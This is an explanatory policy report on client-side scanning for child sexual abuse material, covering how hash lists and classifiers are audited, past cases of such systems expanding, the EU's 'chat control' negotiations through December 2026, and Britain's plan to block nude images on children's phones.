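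A matching code proves that everyone has the same list, but not that the list contains only CSAM. Somebody has to look at the images to confirm that, which most people can't legally do. The officials believe lawmakers could remove this obstacle relatively easily. The IWF already requires companies that license its list to say where and how they use it, according to its *Hash List Global Deployment Audit* (2025), but this doesn't check what the IWF puts on the list.

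Other designs would give auditors more information. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023), each entry carries the digital signature of the organisation that added it, so an auditor who found a political photograph could tell which organisation was responsible. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) developed ways to prove that outside groups have approved a list and that a particular lawful picture isn't on it, and to eventually tell users about false matches. A newspaper could ask for proof that its photograph of a protest wasn't on the list, but this check would happen only if someone thought to request it. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software.

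Apple's rule that organisations under two governments must submit an image could also fail if those governments cooperate. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. Apple could require two countries that distrust each other, but they might disagree about what counts as CSAM, since definitions vary even within the EU.

All these measures protect the list better than they protect the hashing model. Jain and colleagues hid face recognition in the model, so an auditor could check every image on the list and find only apparent CSAM. To find the hidden function, someone would also have to test the model.

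### A ban on sending results

Lawmakers could also ban companies from sending anything off the phone about what a scanner finds. Warnings and local blocks would remain legal, as would blocking uploads that match a list stored on the phone. Scanners that query a server would need an exception. Changing a scanner from blocking material to reporting it would then require a change in the law as well as a software update.

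It would be hard to check that companies were obeying such a ban. Levy and Robinson note that an app already sends the picture in encrypted form, so a secret referral might need only an extra key and a marker. Someone watching the phone's internet traffic might not notice. Experts would have to inspect the app's code, and even that can fail. Abelson and colleagues recount that a team at the US National Security Agency failed to find the traps an engineer had hidden in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines. The scientist in charge at the agency had been certain his people could find any back door in a program of up to 10,000 lines.

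The ban on reporting also wouldn't limit what a scanner looks for. Even if a scanner never reported anything, a government could use it to stop people sharing a photograph of a massacre. Police would probably oppose the ban because it would deprive them of leads.

Abelson and colleagues consider it very dangerous to rely on the law alone. They mention a 2006 EU directive that made telecommunications companies store data about everyone's calls and internet connections. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2014. The case supports both sides, because the court did protect privacy, but only after eight years.

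### Have such systems expanded before?

Critics often predict function creep, the extension of a system beyond its original purpose. China provides an alarming example of a filter that did more than advertised. In 2009 its government ordered that all new PCs come with Green Dam, a program advertised as a pornography filter. It also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. The political search was already in the software when researchers examined it that June, so this wasn't really a case of gradual expansion. A programming flaw also let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

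Britain offers a better example of a system being extended to a new purpose. In 2004 the internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that blocked web pages on the IWF's list. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The order was public, and it gave BT's system a second list rather than adding films to the IWF's. Abelson and colleagues predict that scanning on phones would expand in a similar way, with courts first ordering scanners to block intimate images shared without consent, and copyright owners then bringing their own cases.

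Hash matching also spread to other material. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube publicly announced a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which was also a separate list.

There is little evidence that anyone has secretly expanded the abuse lists. Levy and Robinson say they have seen no sign over the years that technology companies manipulate the lists. Their statement is mildly reassuring, but both are officials with ties to an intelligence agency, and outsiders can't inspect the lists to confirm it.

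Some systems do seem to keep to one purpose. Abelson and colleagues give the example of scanners and copiers that won't copy banknotes. These machines check everyone's documents and block some, yet they have caused little alarm. They look for features that central banks deliberately put on banknotes and that other documents, such as protest leaflets, don't have. Abuse images have no such fixed mark, so a scanner for them needs a list or a classifier that somebody can change.

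There has also been political pressure to widen the targets. Anderson notes that officials discussing the EU's plans in 2020 raised terrorism as well as child abuse, and that Britain's online safety bill covered both. But he says that for encrypted messages, the British and EU proposals extended scanning only in the name of child safety. The IWF's paper on upload prevention defines it as stopping "harmful or illegal content such as CSAM", which is broader than the use the paper recommends. This may just be loose drafting, but the same software would work with any list.

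We can't judge from these examples how likely expansion is, partly because people rarely write about a list that stayed the same. In the British and American cases, expansion happened openly, through a court order or a new list. Cryptographic proofs would do little to prevent that, because they can show that a list has changed but can't stop a judge from ordering a second list. Secret subversion is harder to rule out. For decades, American and German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to foreign governments.

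### Why a classifier is harder to audit

An auditor with legal permission can check a list entry by entry, looking at the picture behind each one, asking who added it and comparing this month's list with last month's. A classifier can't be checked this way because none of its millions of parameters corresponds to a particular target. Retraining may change many of them at once, whether the developer wanted to fix a mistake about babies in nappies or add a new kind of picture.

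Auditors therefore have to test a classifier with examples, and can find only the behaviour they think to test for. Someone could train the classifier to react to a symbol or a face that appears in none of the auditors' test pictures. Anderson adds that an attacker could interfere with the training data, its labels or even the order in which it is used. Keeping the training data secret, as developers must with CSAM, makes such interference harder for outsiders to discover.

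The kind of scanner that might find freshly generated abuse images is therefore also the hardest to hold to one purpose.

Nudity classifiers are easier to test than CSAM classifiers, since pictures of naked adults are generally legal. Researchers could run a nudity classifier on a million lawful photographs, including some of protests, religious symbols and politicians' faces, and publish a list of everything it blocked. They would have to repeat the test after every update.

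## What has the European Union decided about scanning private messages?

Companies may scan unencrypted private messages in the EU for child sexual abuse until April 2028, but no EU law requires them to. Lawmakers haven't agreed on what should happen after that. In June 2026 they provisionally agreed to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning, but by early December the Irish government, which was leading the talks for the member states, had proposed weakening that exemption.

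### Two laws with one nickname

Opponents use the name "chat control" for two different laws, so reports in 2026 that the EU had stopped chat control, was reviving it, and was still negotiating it were all true.

One of the laws is a temporary exception to the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. On 21 December 2020, a change of definitions extended the directive to messaging apps and webmail, so companies that had been scanning those services lost their legal basis for doing so. In July 2021 lawmakers passed an exception that let them continue, and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The exception allows companies to scan but doesn't require them to.

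The European Commission proposed the other law, a permanent regulation, on 11 May 2022, and it is still not in force. According to Council of the EU (2025), the proposal would oblige online services to prevent, detect, report and remove CSAM, and to detect grooming. It would also create an EU Centre to support this work. The proposal's most disputed feature is the detection order, which would require a service to search for abuse material.

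### How compulsory scanning became voluntary

The Commission's proposal came closer than any other EU proposal to requiring the scanning of private phones. It would have let authorities make hosting companies and messaging services search all their users' content. It didn't exempt encrypted services, and searching encrypted messages would have meant scanning them on users' devices.

The European Parliament rejected that idea in 2023. It kept detection orders but wanted them to apply only to suspects, for a limited time and as a last resort, with a judge's approval. It also excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

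The member states took two years longer to agree on a common position. EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026) reports that seven governments in a row failed to broker one in the Council. Denmark and its allies wanted large-scale compulsory scanning, including of encrypted messages, while Poland, Czechia and the Netherlands were among those opposed. Denmark eventually brokered a deal without compulsory scanning, which the Council adopted on 26 November 2025.

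Under the Council's version, services would have to assess the risk that people use them to spread abuse material or groom children, and national authorities could order them to remove or block illegal content (Pingen, 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). Scanning would stay voluntary, but the temporary permission for it would become permanent.

| Text | Must services scan? | Whose content? | Does it reach encrypted messages? |
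|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, May 2022 | Yes, if an authority orders it | All users of the service | Yes |
| Parliament's position, 2023 | Yes, if a judge orders it | Suspected users or groups | No |
| Council's position, November 2025 | No, but they may | All users of the service | No |
| Temporary exception, July 2026 | No, but they may | All users of the service | No |

Parliament is more worried about privacy, yet it is the one that wants to force companies to scan. A compulsory order against a suspect affects few people, while a voluntary scan can affect everyone who uses the service. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan under the temporary exception (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

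Critics also doubt that scanning would stay voluntary. One article collected in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) argues that the Council's rules would reward services that scan and penalise those that don't. This is plausible, because a company that has to show a regulator how it reduces risk could easily point to scanning. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party who campaigns against both laws, called the deal a "Trojan Horse". However, Euronews (2025) reported that the technology industry broadly welcomed it, though the lobby group CCIA Europe insisted that the final law must keep communications confidential, including encrypted ones.

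### The exception lapses and comes back

The temporary exception was due to run out before the permanent law was ready, so in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it for two years. Parliament agreed on 11 March 2026, by 458 votes to 103 with 63 abstentions, but attached conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*. The Council wanted the extension without changes. Their talks broke down on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports.

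Parliament voted again on 26 March. According to Breyer, whom Tsai quotes, it first voted by a majority of one to reject the use of software to judge unknown private photos and texts, and the rest of the proposal then failed too. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern the same day, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The exception expired on 3 April, though several large companies said they would keep scanning.

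Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, then helped to revive the bill by asking the governments in June to approve it, although her chamber had voted it down. Politico's diplomatic sources called this step "without precedent", according to an article that Tsai quotes. The Council adopted its position on 2 July, which sent the bill to a second reading. At that stage, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 votes, to reject or amend the Council's text, rather than a majority of those voting.

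On 9 July, 314 members voted against the law and 276 for it, with 17 abstentions. The law survived because its opponents needed 361 votes to reject it. An amendment to limit the scanning of private messages to suspects identified by the courts also fell short, with 322 votes for and 255 against. Parliament did add an exclusion for encrypted messages.

Regulation 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028. The Polish version of the published law, *Rozporządzenie Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady (UE) 2026/1881* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gives its date as 24 July. The EU's rules allowed the law to pass even though most of those who voted in Parliament opposed it, so the result doesn't prove that Parliament supports scanning everyone's messages.

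### "Is, has been or will be applied"

The new exception, set out in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), lets companies look for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming, but not in audio. A person must confirm any new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to determine what a conversation is about. Companies must publish their error rates and can keep data about a suspected case for no more than 12 months.

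The exclusion for encryption covers messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend it to a picture that is still on the phone waiting to be encrypted. Australia's exception for encrypted services, by contrast, leaves room to argue for checking a picture before it is encrypted.

Breyer calls the exclusion symbolic because companies don't scan encrypted messages anyway. He is right about current practice, but the wording also prevents companies from using the exception to start scanning encrypted messages on phones. It doesn't ban such client-side scanning, but a company that does it has to comply with the ordinary rules of the ePrivacy Directive. Regulation 2026/1881 doesn't settle whether a filter that blocks a picture without telling anyone would break those rules.

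### What lawmakers were still arguing about in December 2026

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate laws in meetings called trilogues. By June 2026 they had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent regulation too. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, published leaked documents showing this and concluded that client-side scanning was probably no longer under consideration. Tar (2026), in *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*, reported that a trilogue on 29 June then produced compromises on nearly everything except detection.

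The remaining disagreements are about what companies may search for, whose messages they may search, and whether a judge has to approve. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which the news site netzpolitik.org published, sets out the positions. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, says that at least nine governments wanted voluntary searches to cover known material, new material and grooming. Several others wanted the searches to cover known and new material, and some only known material. France and Hungary refused to drop grooming from the searches. France also presented excluding encrypted messages as a concession the governments had already made to Parliament.

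Parliament wanted companies to search only for known material, and only in the accounts of specific users, with a judge's permission. According to Meister, the governments point out that police can already get a suspect's data from the provider and examine it themselves. This is a good practical objection, because a targeted order might add little to what police can do now, and it can't uncover an offender whom nobody suspects.

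In September, Ireland proposed "search plans" as a compromise. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a company would apparently describe in such a plan which technology it would use and how it would avoid mistakes. The plan could target specific parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. Germany's negotiators weren't sure what a search plan was, and they rejected the idea before the meeting.

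"Specific parts of a service" could be a very broad target. If the part is the photo-sharing function of a messaging app, the plan covers nearly everyone who uses the app. The Council also insisted that the new system detect at least as many cases as voluntary scanning does now, and worried that it might detect fewer if companies could monitor only individual users. It is hard to see how a narrowly targeted system could meet that condition.

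The trilogue on 29 September produced no deal on private messages, but negotiators agreed on the tasks of the EU Centre. There was little dispute about public content. The Centre would be able to search public social media posts and publicly accessible cloud storage for both known and new abuse material.

By November the talks had become bad-tempered. According to the cable, Ireland was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and involving the leaders of its political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

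Encryption then became an issue again when a proposal leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland wanted to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Reuter reports that negotiators were also discussing a package that would combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, called this ridiculous, arguing that adding measures to mass surveillance is hardly a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

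The leaked proposal would allow but not require companies to scan content on users' devices. Services such as Signal and WhatsApp, which once threatened to leave Britain over a similar plan, seem unlikely to volunteer. Companies would face more pressure to scan if a regulator could mark them down for failing to reduce their risks, because they could not defend themselves simply by citing the explicit protection.

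Ambassadors from the member states met on 2 December to discuss their mandate for the final round of talks. Reuter wrote that afternoon that a deal at the next trilogue, on 8 December, was far from certain, but didn't report what the ambassadors had decided. If that meeting produces no deal, companies can keep scanning under the temporary exception for another 16 months.

### What part did AI-generated material play?

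AI-generated abuse material had very little to do with the origins of either law. The first exception dates from 2021, and the Commission proposed the permanent regulation about three months before the open-weight image model that became a standard tool for making fake sexual images was released.

Regulation 2026/1881 doesn't mention AI-generated images, even though lawmakers adopted it after the Grok scandal. It refers to artificial intelligence only as a tool companies can use to detect abuse. The regulation didn't need to mention such images, because it takes its definition of CSAM from a 2011 directive that already covers realistic images of children. But if lawmakers had considered AI a main reason for scanning, they would probably have said so in the 44 paragraphs that explain the law's purpose.

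The arguments reported from the November cable weren't about AI either. Spain's representative said civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Commission's representative said legal uncertainty was keeping some companies from searching on a large scale across the EU.

The EU has mostly dealt with AI in other laws. It banned nudification tools and CSAM generators through the AI Act. In June 2026, negotiators also agreed on a directive that updates the criminal law on child sexual abuse to cover "new technological offences", according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

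Campaigners have linked the two subjects more directly. On 24 March 2026, ten days before the exception expired, the IWF pointed out that EU politicians had been outraged by Grok in January but were about to let the legal cover for detection lapse. It argued that tougher laws against generating abuse images mean "nothing if the systems that detect and remove it are switched off".

That goes too far, and the IWF doesn't seem to mean it literally, because in the same statement it asks for its lists to be used to keep abuse images out of training data. That helps whether or not anybody scans messages. But the IWF is right that bans on generation won't stop every image, and that somebody has to find and remove the ones that circulate.

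The exception IWF wanted to save covers companies that check messages on their own servers, which is more limited than scanning phones. IWF argues that the EU needs both controls on AI and detection on services that can already read what users send. The EU could do both without extending detection to encrypted apps.

AI matters most to the dispute over whether scanning should cover new material or only known material. Parliament's limit to known material would exclude newly generated images, while many governments want a wider scope that would let companies look for them with classifiers. AI therefore strengthens the case for classifier scanning, which makes the most mistakes and which Parliament narrowly voted against in March.

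### Is it proportionate?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and personal data. Under Article 52, a law can limit these rights only if it:

1. sets out the limit in law;
2. respects the essence of the right, so that something meaningful is left of it;
3. is necessary, and genuinely serves a public interest or protects other people's rights;
4. is proportionate to that aim.

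Regulation 2026/1881 states that voluntary scanning interferes with the rights of all users of a service. People disagree about whether protecting children justifies checking the messages of those who are not suspected of anything, though hardly anyone disputes that it is a legitimate aim.

According to Meister, the Council's own lawyers consider it unlawful to search private communications without suspicion, and they objected to the compromise under discussion in June because it still involved a general search. They saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, says any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. There is a precedent in the EU's data retention law, which its highest court struck down in 2014.

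Supporters can reply that children have rights under the Charter too. Article 24 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, and sharing abuse images violates the dignity of the children in them. This is a serious argument because a court has to weigh the victims' rights as well as those of the people sending messages. But a primary consideration doesn't automatically override all others, so the Charter alone doesn't settle the question.

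Companies can choose whether to scan, but Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, says that doesn't make mass surveillance lawful. From the user's point of view he is clearly right, because a person whose photos a company checks can only accept the scanning or switch to another service.

The time limit may be more important. The explanatory part of Regulation 2026/1881 describes restrictions that "permanently" involve general monitoring of everyone's communications as a particular concern. This is a problem for governments that want to make the exception permanent. It is also a small problem for the exception itself, because by April 2028 successive versions will have been in force for nearly seven years, with one gap of four months.

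Before the ambassadors met, nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Researchers' objections to scanning don't all apply equally to the current plans. The warning that a scanner on the phone creates new security weaknesses barely applies when a company checks unencrypted messages on its own servers, but it would apply if Ireland's proposal led to scanning on devices. Concerns about false alarms and searches without suspicion apply in both cases.

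Child-protection groups have responded mainly by stressing the dangers of delay. Eurochild, a network of children's rights organisations, complained that protection had lagged behind the growth of online abuse while governments argued for three years. It also publicised a coalition statement calling for a permanent legal basis to detect every form of abuse, including grooming. On 2 December the IWF told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay" (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). In July the Children's Rights Alliance had asked Ireland for lasting protections that also balanced privacy rights (Murphy, 2026, *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*).

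Urgency is a reason to decide soon, but it doesn't show that searching everyone's messages is proportionate. Proportionality depends partly on how many children the scanning helps to protect and how many innocent people it exposes, and the EU has poor figures for both. Digitale Gesellschaft notes that the Commission's own assessment is inconclusive on proportionality.

Regulation 2026/1881 should improve the evidence on scanning. Companies must publish their first reports, including error rates, by about the end of January 2027. Member states must report by the summer of 2027 how many children the scanning helped to identify and how many offenders were convicted. By about the end of January 2028, the Commission must assess whether the exception is proportionate. The governments hoped to make voluntary scanning permanent on 8 December 2026, before any of these reports were due.

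## Why is Britain preparing to require nudity blocking on phones?

While EU negotiators argued about messages, British politicians focused on phones and tablets. In 2025 and 2026 Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, proposed amending two bills to require anti-CSAM software on every phone and tablet supplied in the country. The government has since announced a different plan to block nude images on any phone or tablet whose user hasn't proved they are an adult.

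### Lord Nash's amendments

Nash's amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would have given ministers 12 months to require "tamper-proof system software" on phones and tablets. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, the software would have had to be highly effective at stopping people from recording, sending or viewing CSAM, including live video. Adults' phones would have needed it as well as children's.

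The amendment's definition of CSAM included AI-generated images. It covered some drawings and cartoons, as well as pseudo-photographs, which in British law are images that look like photographs, however they were made. The case for scanning devices leads to roughly this kind of law, because the software would have had to judge new images on everybody's phone.

The software could not have reported anyone, because the amendment barred it from sending data off the device or working out who the user was. Nash added that rule late, and his earlier amendment, in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, placed the same requirement on manufacturers but had no rule about data.

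Nash, who told the House that he invests in software companies, said the hard part was reaching 99% accuracy with under 1% false positives. He was confident that developers could do it, but he didn't name a product that had. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would block 50 pictures on a phone with 5,000 lawful ones. Because abuse images are rare, nearly all the pictures blocked across the country would be lawful. An adult whose photographs the software wrongly blocked would have had no way to turn it off.

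Nash accepted that it is sometimes hard to tell a 16- or 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and suggested that the government might start with younger children. He said that at least half of the children being abused are under 13. Starting with younger children would have avoided many cases of mistaking young adults for children, but it would have left out boys aged 14 to 17. A government consultation paper, quoted in the policy analysis *Scanning the Screen*, describes these boys as particularly at risk of sextortion, or blackmail with sexual images.

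Nash withdrew the amendment in March 2026. The minister had told him there was "no difference between us" on the aim and that the government wanted to do more work on whether the technology was feasible.

### The demand to Apple and Google

In December 2025 the government set a goal of making it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. Progress was slow, and Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, resigned in May 2026, citing the prime minister's indecision on the issue as one reason.

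On 8 June the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave technology companies three months to act. The UK Government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* said that companies such as Apple and Google must detect and block nude images on children's phones and tablets, including ones already in use. If they didn't, ministers would bring in a law that imposed fines and, as a last resort, might make executives criminally liable.

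The government announced its plan only 13 days after a public consultation on children's online lives had closed. The consultation drew 116,211 responses and included questions about nude images. The government had not published the answers to those questions when it made the announcement, which *Scanning the Screen* says could invite a legal challenge.

The policy continued under Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister by September. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told MPs on 8 September that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments" and that there had been progress on blocking, rather than blurring, nude images on children's devices. But she said the proposals did not "meet the scale of this crisis", so the government would legislate (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). It would also require the apps children use to stop them seeing or sharing nudity.

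The next day the UK Government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* set out three principles for the new law:

1. Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images, so the block must cover the camera and other companies' apps.
2. The filter must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
3. Only an adult who proves their age through a robust check should be able to remove it.

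This list omits privacy, although the government had said in June that companies must not threaten privacy or collect any data. The bill may still include such a rule, and ministers could copy one from Nash's amendment. But until they publish a text, nobody can tell whether the law will forbid filters from reporting what they find.

Nandy gave no date for the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*). She said the government would reconsider whether it needed a law if the companies acted first. As of early December 2026, the government doesn't seem to have published a bill or a consultation on one.

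### What phones already do

Apple's Communication Safety, a nudity warning for children released in 2021, is the closest existing system to the plan. At first it checked only pictures in Messages. Apple later added video and other ways of sharing, such as AirDrop and FaceTime video messages, according to TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024). 9to5Mac reported that Apple also turned it on by default for 13- to 17-year-olds with iOS 26.

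If the classifier flags a picture that a child has received or wants to send, the phone blurs it, warns the child and offers help, such as contacting someone they trust. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs it to see the picture. Older children can dismiss the warning. Apple says it doesn't receive the picture or learn that the classifier flagged it.

In March 2026 Apple introduced age checks for iPhone and iPad users in Britain. Users can prove they are over 18 with an identity document or a credit card. Apple's Communication Safety feature is on by default for everyone under 18 and for adults who haven't completed the check, according to The Stack. Google's equivalent is optional and works in its own Messages app.

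Both systems leave large gaps. The government complained in June that Apple's nudity detection didn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging services. Apple's feature can check pictures that a child chooses to share in some third-party apps, according to Apple's *Check for sensitive images and videos in Screen Time on iPhone*. Apple also offers developers an optional tool for detecting nudity.

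| | Nash's March amendment | Communication Safety | Government's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose devices? | Everyone's | Those of children and unverified adults | Those of children and unverified adults |
| What must the software recognise? | CSAM | Nudity, and now gore and violence | Nudity |
| Where does it work? | Across the device | Mainly in Apple's own communication apps | Across the device, including the camera |
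| What does it do? | Blocks | Blurs and warns, with a passcode for some younger children | Blocks |
| Who can turn it off? | Nobody | A parent, in the settings | An adult who proves their age |

The government's plan gives software an easier task than Nash's amendment did, because a nudity filter doesn't have to determine the age of the person in the picture. The plan does depend on age checks, however, to establish the age of the phone's user.

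Blocking the camera would be the biggest change. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, told MPs that a classifier can stop the camera from rendering a nude picture, so the photograph never exists. As evidence that this is possible, the government cites HarmBlock, an Android-only product from the British company SafeToNet, but gives no error rates for it. SafeToNet's Richard Pursey welcomed the plan. In an interview for *‘A huge risk to child safety’* (Metz, 2026), he complained that Apple's features "don't get to where the harm is happening". He has a point about the gaps, though his company sells a product that would fill them.

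Older phones are another problem. About 10% of Apple devices worldwide lack the software that Apple's system needs, and about 5% of Android devices are too old for Google's, according to *New Scientist* figures cited in *Scanning the Screen*. Children may be more likely than adults to have such phones. A Conservative spokesman told MPs that 90% of 12-year-olds use hand-me-downs. The filter might also already be off on a second-hand phone if a parent had proved they were an adult and then passed the phone on without resetting it.

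Apple's Communication Safety has already expanded beyond nudity. In the 8 June debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety* (2026), an MP asked Narayan to include extreme violence and self-harm in the plan. He replied that platforms already had a duty to deal with such content and that classifiers for violence were much harder to build. That same week, Apple (2026) previewed its new child-safety features. In iOS 27, Communication Safety also covers gore and violence, according to BGR's *Apple Wants To Prove That An iPhone Is The Best Phone*. This is literally function creep, although warning a child about a gory video is hardly sinister, and Apple made the change openly, without waiting for a law.

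### Why ministers turned to phones

The government's main concern is self-generated imagery, meaning sexual images that children take of themselves, often after someone has groomed or coerced them. The IWF considers the term inadequate because it seems to blame the child, but uses it because police and others in the field recognise it.

IWF's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) says that 85% of the reports it acted on in 2025 contained at least one self-generated image or video. Self-generated material made up a smaller share of the files themselves, 25% of images and 45% of videos, because a report can cover many files and counts toward the 85% if even one is self-generated.

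Nandy confused the two measures in September when she told MPs that 91% of "these images" were self-generated. That was the share of reports in 2024, and Hansard marks the passage as corrected. The smaller figures are still serious, at 111,610 images and 28,666 videos in 2025, about 18% of them in Category A, the most extreme class.

A British law could prevent only some of this. The IWF deals with material from around the world, so many of the children presumably live outside Britain. Often, someone records the child remotely, for instance over a video call. The plan for phones and tablets wouldn't cover such a call if the child used a laptop's webcam.

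The government also points to sextortion. The Report Remove service received 19 reports of it in 2022, 394 in 2025, and more in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of the increase may be due to more children hearing about the service, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise in three years.

Blocking suits this problem well. If a child's phone can't take a nude picture, a blackmailer has no real image to threaten the child with, and nobody has to find and remove copies afterwards. A frightened child who is being pressured may be glad of an excuse not to send one. Blocking is less likely to stop a boy who thinks he is flirting with a girl his own age, because he wants to send the picture and may look for another device.

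Ministers turned to phones because children were sending real photographs, not because they had given up on controlling AI. AI-generated images played almost no part in the government's case. Neither the September announcement nor Nandy's statement mentions them, and the June announcement mentions AI only in a supporting quotation from Soma Sara of the campaign group Everyone's Invited. Peers discussed AI-generated images in March, when Baroness Benjamin described fakes in which an adult survivor appears to abuse her younger self. But the government had announced a separate ban to deal with nudification tools.

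### Would it stop anyone making AI-generated CSAM?

The new law would barely hinder an adult who generates abuse images. He could prove his age and turn off the filter, and the law wouldn't apply to his computer if he ran the model there. Nash's amendment would have hindered him more, because it aimed to stop him viewing the images on his phone whatever his age. But it wouldn't have covered his computer unless ministers used a power in the amendment to add other kinds of device.

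The plan could do more about fakes that teenagers make of each other. If the filter worked, a 15-year-old who used a nudification tool on his phone wouldn't be able to see or send the result, and his classmates' phones should block it too. But he could still use a laptop, and a filter that detects only nudity might let through a fake of a girl in a bikini or transparent clothes, like many of the pictures Grok produced.

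It would also help some victims of blackmail. A filter on a child's phone could stop the child from taking the real nude pictures an extortionist demands, though it couldn't stop him from making fake ones. Over time, fewer real pictures would leave offenders with less material for training models.

The filter would block some pictures that a child has good reason to send. A 16-year-old might need to show a doctor a rash, and a girl trying to get a picture removed might have to upload it to Report Remove. The government hasn't said how it would allow for either.

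### Signal's threat to leave

Signal, the encrypted messaging service, responded on the day of the June announcement with *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026). It called the plan a "dystopian combination of age verification and content scanning" that would endanger everyone and give Apple, Google and Microsoft more control over people's information. Signal considered it "cold comfort" that pictures would be processed only on the phone, because a government could later have the software look for political speech. It also predicted that such tools would eventually report people to the authorities automatically.

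Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said the company would rather leave a market than weaken its privacy guarantees. The Star's *Signal’s Whittaker threatens UK exit amid phone-screening plan* notes that she made the same threat in 2023 over the bill that became the Online Safety Act. Signal stayed in Britain after that law passed.

Signal might not have to change anything if Apple and Google put the block in their operating systems, since the phone could stop a nude picture from being taken or displayed in any app. The separate duty on apps that the government announced in September threatens Signal more directly, because it could require Signal itself to check pictures before encrypting them.

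The statement exaggerates when it says the government wants to scan all content on all devices, because adults who prove their age would be exempt. It is right that every adult would have to choose between an age check and a filter. The government has not proposed automatic reporting, but ministers could do much to ease fears of it by writing June's promise about data into the bill.

Police already want more than nudity blocking, although they are not asking for reporting. The National Crime Agency (2026) welcomed the plan as one of six changes it wanted. Another was for companies to remove features that let offenders message children on end-to-end encrypted apps. That would restrict children's access to encrypted messaging rather than scan what they send.

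Signal, one of the fiercest opponents of scanning phones, wants tighter control of AI. Its proposed alternatives to scanning include "meaningful guardrails" on AI and better funding for education and social services.

Whittaker also said that nobody has shown technology that can do this robustly and safely. The industry group techUK told The Stack that the technology exists, but that deploying it is "far more complex than simply flicking a switch". Both can be right, because a classifier can catch most nude pictures without making it "impossible" to share them, the word the government keeps using. If the law required sharing to be impossible, companies would have to set their filters so strictly that they also blocked many harmless pictures.

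### Age checks for adults

Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the plan a "backdoor digital ID requirement" that children could easily get around. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital privacy, said it would force every adult through a "digital ID checkpoint". In the Commons, Suella Braverman of the Reform party made a similar complaint about surveillance and digital ID for the whole population. Narayan called this a "remarkable mischaracterisation" and accused her party of backing tech billionaires, but did not address her concerns about surveillance and digital ID.

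A better reply is that the phone only needs to know whether its user is over 18. Apple already lets apps ask for a child's age range without learning the date of birth, and one check on the phone could replace separate checks by many apps. However, somebody has to examine the identity document or card first, and adults who have neither would need another method. Software that estimates age from a face is one possibility, but it would turn away some people in their early twenties. An adult who failed or refused the check would have a phone that blocks lawful pictures, including their own.

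It is also unclear who would be responsible for mistakes. *Scanning the Screen* says data protection law might not treat Apple or Google as responsible for processing pictures that never leave the phone, though some lawyers argue that it should, because the companies decide how the software works. It adds that the government's proposal doesn't mention the data protection regulator.

Child-protection groups mostly support the plan. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, said that more children face devastating harm every day the protections are missing. The IWF expects blocking to have an immediate effect, but says no single measure is enough. Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, also said there were "no silver bullets", but argued that companies had the power to act and had been slow to use it.

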